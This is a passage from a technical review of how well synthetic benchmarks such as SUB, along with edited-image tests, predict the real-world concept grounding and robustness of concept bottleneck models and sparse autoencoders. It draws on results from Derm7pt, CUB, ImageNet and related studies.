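One clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that high concept accuracy proves grounding. The independent CBM is such a case, because it got 96.7% of concepts right on CUB photographs but missed most of the inserted attributes on SUB. The counterexample holds however often Blue Jays have grey crowns in nature, as long as the crown is visible in the picture and the picture's style didn't cause the miss. The missing test on unaltered generated birds matters because it would help check whether style was the cause. Results on real images also count against the claim, since Alshami and colleagues found that most of the evidence for a part usually lies outside that part.

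A pass proves much less. A CBM that scored 100% on SUB would have identified 17 attributes in clear pictures of 33 species. It could still fail on the other 95 concepts in the usual list, or on a bird half hidden by leaves. If its developers had trained it on similar generated pictures, it might have learned how FLUX renders grey crowns rather than how they look in photographs.

SUB has 50 images of each species-attribute pairing, so a perfect score on one pairing doesn't rule out a failure rate of several percent, even on similar generated images. A detector that fails on 6% of such images would still get all 50 right about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045).

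### When the real task works the same way

Skirzyński and colleagues argue that a synthetic result should carry over to real tasks that share the mechanism behind it. Their generators let them identify that mechanism by changing one factor at a time.

Their example is government agencies using models to check whether people have filled in every mandatory section of a form. A form is valid only if many conditions all hold, as a Sudoku board is valid only if all 27 constraints hold. Small errors in the concept detectors should therefore add up and lead to many valid forms being rejected, as happened with the boards.

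This is convincing about the direction of the effect but not its size. On the sharper Sudoku images, 25.4% of boards had a wrong concept. That is about half the share expected if errors were independent, because one misread digit can cause errors in three constraints. On a form, each box usually belongs to one condition, so the errors may be closer to independent. With 27 conditions and equally good detectors, the same AND rule could then affect about twice as many cases.

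The argument also depends on knowing that the same mechanism operates in generated images and real photographs. With a form, anyone can read the rule. Correcting listed concepts also clearly can't supply a missing one, whether the task involves robots or skin lesions, though a dermatologist may not know that a concept is missing. It is harder to judge whether a mechanism is shared when it lies in what a network has learned. Models trained on machine-labelled concepts lost accuracy when someone corrected those concepts, apparently because the raw scores carried other information about the robot. Nobody could tell from the task alone whether models trained on photographs would do the same.

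### The result that recurred on real images

Skirzyński and colleagues tested this on two real datasets. Derm7pt contains close-up photographs of skin lesions, with seven concepts that clinicians labelled and a diagnosis to predict. The other dataset was the first 25 species in CUB, about 1,400 photographs. They used all 312 attributes as the crowdworkers recorded them, without the usual majority vote, so these labels are noisy.

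On each dataset they trained an ordinary CBM on the human labels and a label-free CBM on scores from CLIP. They then corrected the predicted concepts with their true values, choosing the concepts in the same way as for the robots. The table gives task accuracy by the number of concepts they could correct per image:

| Dataset and source of concept labels | None | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | All |
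|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt, clinicians | 69.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% | 83.8% | – | 83.8% |
| Derm7pt, CLIP | 69.7% | 62.4% | 60.0% | 60.2% | – | 68.8% |
| CUB, crowdworkers | 39.6% | 43.6% | – | – | 42.5% | 70.6% |
| CUB, CLIP | 84.8% | 83.6% | – | – | 83.3% | 44.5% |

The main contrast, between human and CLIP concept labels, also appeared on real photographs. Correcting every concept raised accuracy by 14.8 points on Derm7pt and 31.0 points on CUB when people had labelled the concepts. With CLIP's labels, the same correction lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on Derm7pt and 40.3 points on CUB.

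The pattern within each row carried over less well. On the robots, a label-free CBM with the incomplete list got steadily worse, from 71.9% with no corrections to 60.8% with one, 57.3% with three and 53.6% with all. On Derm7pt, the damage was greatest after a few corrections and had nearly disappeared once every concept was correct. On CUB, up to ten corrections made almost no difference, but correcting everything caused a severe drop. Ten is a small share of CUB's 312 attributes, which may explain why the first corrections had so little effect, but nobody could have predicted the Derm7pt or CUB pattern from the robot results.

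The CUB figures come from a single training run, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. The Derm7pt figures are averages over five runs for the clinicians' labels and three runs for CLIP's labels.

The comparison also leaves the cause on photographs uncertain. On the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues saw a similar drop when they gave each model its own answers back, which pointed to leakage, but the photograph results don't include that control. They also cover only the effect of automated labels on ordinary and label-free CBMs. The findings about missing foot types, the language model's mistakes on knees, fixed weights and Sudoku all rest on the generated data and the argument from shared mechanisms.

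### Do artificial tests predict natural ones?

Research on ordinary image classifiers offers more direct comparisons, because some groups have tested the same models on both artificial and natural changes. The best-known early result, from *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), was discouraging. The study tested 204 ImageNet models on artificial changes, including noise, blur, simulated weather and deliberate attacks, and on natural ones. One of the natural tests was ImageNetV2, a second set of photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

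A model that is more accurate on ordinary photographs will usually also be more accurate on unusual ones, so comparing raw scores would mostly show which models are good in general. Taori and colleagues therefore measured *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed images − accuracy expected from the ordinary score.

If models that score 80% on ordinary images typically score 70% on changed ones, a model that scores 80% and 75% has an effective robustness of 5 percentage points.

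Effective robustness on artificially corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. By contrast, a model's ordinary ImageNet accuracy predicted its ImageNetV2 accuracy almost perfectly. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was a better predictor than the average over all of them, but none predicted robustness consistently across the natural tests.

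Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had learned from the same clear-weather photographs. The researchers compared their scores on artificially damaged versions of such photographs with their scores on real photographs taken in bad weather or at night:

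| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, so part of their 0.759 correlation probably arises because some models perform better overall. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of overall performance and found little correlation left. The studies also used different tasks and models, so this may not explain the whole difference between their results.

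The individual results matter more for SUB. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Artificial snow was the best predictor, although people can see that it looks different from real snow. Looking like a photograph, or sharing a name with the real condition, is therefore a poor guide to whether the scores will agree. SUB's realism makes it possible to test models trained on photographs, but doesn't show that their scores will carry over to real photographs.

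#### Pictures from modern generators

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) generated images with a diffusion model rather than making simple changes to existing photographs, such as adding noise or artificial fog. They added a control that makes snow, fog or a painting style gradually stronger. They trained a classifier on photographs of ten kinds of object, then tested it on generated images of bad weather and on real bad-weather photographs. Accuracy on the generated images stayed near 95% in mild weather and fell as the weather worsened, but even at the strongest setting it was higher than on the real photographs.

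Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs are harder because they also differ in quality, size and noise. Tests that change one thing at a time generally miss such combined effects. Adding only fog to an image isolates the effect of fog, but in practice fog comes with dirty lenses and poor light, so the total error is larger.

The ranking of models also changed with the strength of a single generated effect. One vision transformer, a common type of image network, did better than the models it was compared with under a mild painting style but worse under a strong one. The ranking may therefore not hold for real photographs.

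They also measured how filtering pictures affects the results. Generators sometimes produce pictures that no longer show the intended object, and these have to be removed. A common CLIP-based filter removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it removed were disproportionately hard, so the classifier looked more robust than it was. Their own filter removed only 12% of the good pictures. SUB ranks pictures by confidence, which may inflate its scores for the same reason.

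*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) first tested models on plain generated images of ImageNet classes, a control that SUB lacks. The prompts specified only a photo of the object, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. Accuracy fell only when the images also contained deliberate changes in content, by up to 11.9% for the most commonly selected changes. In that case, the failures came from the edits rather than the style of the generated images.

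This doesn't settle the question for SUB, because the answer seems to depend on the generator. Dünkel and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier correctly classified 68% of images from plain Stable Diffusion, and 74% after they adapted the generator to ImageNet's photographs. The difference in style evidently lowered accuracy by several points. A CBM's eye-colour detector might be even more sensitive to style.

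*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) found that a classifier could easily tell real photographs from images generated from their descriptions, even when people could not. It tested four recent generators, including FLUX.2, a successor to the one used to make SUB. Among models trained only on generated images, those with higher error on generated images also tended to have higher error on real ones. The paper describes this as agreement in direction at least, and notes that a model can do badly on real images in a way that no test on synthetic data would reveal. SUB's CBMs were instead trained on photographs and tested on generated images, but the visual gap between the two kinds of image is the same.

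#### Choosing between models

Some large differences between models on controlled datasets carry over in part to real images. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) compared networks trained from scratch with networks pretrained on a large collection of other images. With one training method, pretraining raised the average score by 23 points on controlled datasets (from 57.6 to 80.8) and by 17 points on real ones (from 48.9 to 65.9), which included wildlife, satellite and tissue images. More generally, the paper found that large pretrained models did well on controlled data but were often less effective on real data.

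The closest comparison for concept models is less encouraging. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) tested PIP-Net, which uses typical image patches as its concepts, and a Post-hoc CBM built on CLIP. They report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst, such as waterbirds on land.

| | Waterbirds (birds pasted onto backgrounds) | MetaShift (ordinary photographs) |
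|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 25.8% | 84.5% |

PIP-Net did better than the other model on the pasted birds but 32 points worse on MetaShift. The two datasets also show different objects, so the artificial backgrounds may have little to do with the reversal. SUB and X-rays show different objects too, so a model chosen for its result on SUB may not be the better one for X-rays.

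On SUB, the gap between independent and joint training is 6.5 points. Changing either the cut-off for "present" or the choice of labels can shift S+ by more than that. These studies provide no evidence that such a small difference would reliably hold for photographs.

### Editing a picture and comparing it with the original

Most of those studies measured whether a model gets the class right. Klotz and colleagues instead compared a score from human concept labels on real photographs with a score from edited pictures. They tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), not CBMs. An image network such as CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, and an SAE rewrites that list using a set of units, only a few of which (typically 32) are active for any one picture. The SAE learns its units without concept labels and doesn't predict a class. Researchers hope that some units will correspond to things people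 can name.

Klotz and colleagues made two sets of paired pictures with FLUX.2:

- *synCUB* changes one attribute of a bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one. The generator receives a picture of the bird and a reference picture that shows the new attribute. It should keep the bird's identity, pose and background. The set draws on SUB's 33 species and 45 candidate attributes.
- *synCOCO* removes one kind of object, such as every umbrella, from an everyday scene. The generator should leave everything else in place.

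A classifier checked the edits. The researchers then removed failed bird edits by hand and looked at every scene pair that they kept.

To score an SAE, they first used real photographs with human labels to find the units that best match each attribute. An attribute can have one unit or a small group, and the group counts as active if any of its units is. The *TAPAScore* then measures how these units respond to an edit:

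TAPAScore = (change for the added attribute) − (change for the removed attribute).

Each change is the share of pictures in which the matched units are active after the edit, minus the share before it.

Suppose an edit changes the breast from solid to spotted in ten bird pictures. The units for "spotted breast" are active in one picture before the edit and seven after it, a change of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. The units for "solid breast" are active in eight pictures before and five after, a change of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The score is the difference between the two changes, 0.6 − (−0.3) = 0.9. If the units responded only to the species, they would be equally active before and after, so the score would be 0. A perfect response would score 2. In synCOCO nothing is added, so the highest possible score is 1.

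Untrained SAEs and random activity scored near zero on both sets, as they should.

#### Where the two scores agree

Klotz and colleagues tested four SAE designs, each with six different numbers of units, and asked whether the versions that best fit the human labels also had the highest TAPAScores. On birds, fit and TAPAScore were positively correlated for every way of matching units to attributes. On everyday scenes, the correlation was near zero when an attribute could be matched to several units and negative when it could be matched to only one.

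The disagreement came mainly from the larger SAEs. In everyday scenes, adding units kept improving their fit to the labels, but beyond a certain size most designs responded less well to the edits. One design showed the same pattern on birds.

Klotz and colleagues interpret this as a weakness of the label-based score. A unit that responds to streets will match the label "car" fairly well, because cars are usually in streets, but it will stay active when the generator removes the car. This is the same problem as inferring a crown colour from the species, and it is a good reason to use edited pictures as well as labelled photographs. But we can't tell from the low correlation alone which score is wrong. The generator may have left traces where the car was, or filled the gap with something that affects the units.

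The comparison also doesn't test transfer directly, because the two scores measure different things as well as using different pictures. A direct test would measure the same thing in both kinds of picture. For instance, it could check whether the models that most often miss a changed crown in generated pictures also miss unusual crowns in photographs.

The pairs could still be useful for CBMs. If a detector's output for "blue crown" fell from 0.95 to 0.90 after an edit that turned the crown grey, the detector would be almost ignoring the crown. If the output fell to 0.55, the detector would still fail on SUB's S−, but it would clearly be using the crown. SUB can't distinguish these two cases because it has no picture of each bird before the change.

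### Real birds with the wrong colours

Photographs of real birds with unusual combinations of features would test the claim behind SUB without an image generator. A rare mutation gives a few Northern Cardinals yellow feathers instead of red ones. Birds of many species sometimes lack pigment and are partly or entirely white. Lazuli and Indigo Buntings, both in CUB, interbreed where their ranges meet, and the hybrids can have features of both.

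The number needed is not large. Suppose a CBM detected the unusual colour in 41 of 100 photographs of different birds. The standard error would be

√(0.41 × 0.59 / 100) ≈ 0.05,

so the true rate would probably lie between 31% and 51%. That is precise enough to distinguish SUB's result for the independent CBM from the rate of at least 80% that it seems to achieve on ordinary photographs, though not to separate two similar models.

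Real photographs of unusual birds would have their own problems. A hybrid usually differs from its parents in several ways, so a wrong answer wouldn't show which feature caused the error. A yellow cardinal is a better match for SUB than a hybrid bunting because the change is mostly one of colour. People are also more likely to photograph and share the most striking birds. An expert would have to label each photograph, since a crowdworker might record the unusual attribute wrongly.

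CUB itself offers a weaker check. Female Cardinals are mostly brown, but the majority vote gives all Cardinals the same labels. A detector trained on image-level labels should report the colours in each photograph. This test would be unfair to a model trained on class-level labels, because those labels assign the species' colours to female birds.

#### Images from another hospital

The natural check for a medical CBM is to train it on images from one hospital and test it on images from another, where the scanner, the patients and the way findings occur together may all differ. Researchers should score the concepts separately from the diagnosis, because a model's concept predictions can get worse while its diagnostic accuracy holds, or the reverse.

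The survey by Skirzyński and colleagues lists two datasets that would suit a small version of this test, Derm7pt, with 2,022 images, and PH2, with 200. Both are used for diagnosing melanoma and include labels for patterns such as the pigment network, a mesh of brown lines. A CBM that learned these patterns from Derm7pt should also recognise them in PH2. A drop in concept accuracy would show that some of what the model learned didn't transfer, but not how much of the drop came from differences in equipment and how much from differences in patients. Controlled images could help separate these effects.

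Reliance on misleading cues can make a concept model worse than guessing on real medical photographs, and removing the named cues only partly fixes the problem. Enouen and Galhotra tested a Post-hoc CBM on skin images, using training images with misleading cues that correlated with the diagnosis. They measured how often the model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, for which guessing scores 50%. The original model scored 39.3%. After a language model marked the irrelevant concepts and the researchers retrained the CBM to avoid them, it scored 58.0%, with a spread of 11.6 points between runs.

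### Impossible birds and rare ones

There are good reasons not to treat a SUB score as an estimate of error in the field. CUB already dominates research on CBMs, and SUB narrows it to 33 species that FLUX can draw reliably. Those are probably distinctive birds with many photographs online, so the results may not extend to sparrows that even birdwatchers confuse. The generator also affects what the test contains. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always attribute a failure to the change they intended, because that change is correlated with others in the generator's training data. Similarly, the generator's edits in the stability tests didn't always take effect.

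SUB also gives every pairing 50 pictures, however rare it is in nature. To estimate error in the field, each combination would have to count in proportion to how often it occurs:

field error = sum over combinations of (how often it occurs × error on it).

Suppose one bird in 1,000 has an abnormal crown, and a detector is wrong on 59% of those birds and 3% of the others. Its overall error is

0.001 × 0.59 + 0.999 × 0.03 ≈ 3.06%.

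The failure that dominates SUB adds 0.06 points. A birdwatcher who only wants the right species may never notice it.

Some of the generated birds may also be impossible. Nobody is likely to see a White Pelican with a pink crown, so it can seem unfair to penalise a model for missing one. Guessing the crown colour from the species can even be sensible. Suppose a photograph of a Blue Jay is blurred, and the crown's appearance in it is four times as likely if the crown is yellow as if it is blue. If only one Blue Jay in 10,000 has a yellow crown, the chance that this one does is still about 1 in 2,500, so "blue" is a detector's best guess.

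That defence doesn't work well for SUB's pictures, in which people picked the new attribute 94.0% of the time. The crown is visible, and a reader of the concept list expects it to describe that crown. If the detector inferred the colour from the species, "Blue Jay, because the crown is blue" is circular, and the reader has no independent evidence to check the species against.

Unnatural combinations also make the test possible, since only a bird that breaks the usual pairing can show whether a detector responds to the crown or to the species. The pairing is so reliable in nature that researchers have to generate most such birds. Using the same number of pictures for each pairing serves the same purpose, because it stops a few common combinations from deciding the score.

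How much this matters depends on the use. In medicine, doctors may need the concepts most in exceptional cases, such as a knee with severe arthritis but without the bone spurs that usually come with it. If the detector infers bone spurs from the severity of the disease, it will wrongly report them in that knee.
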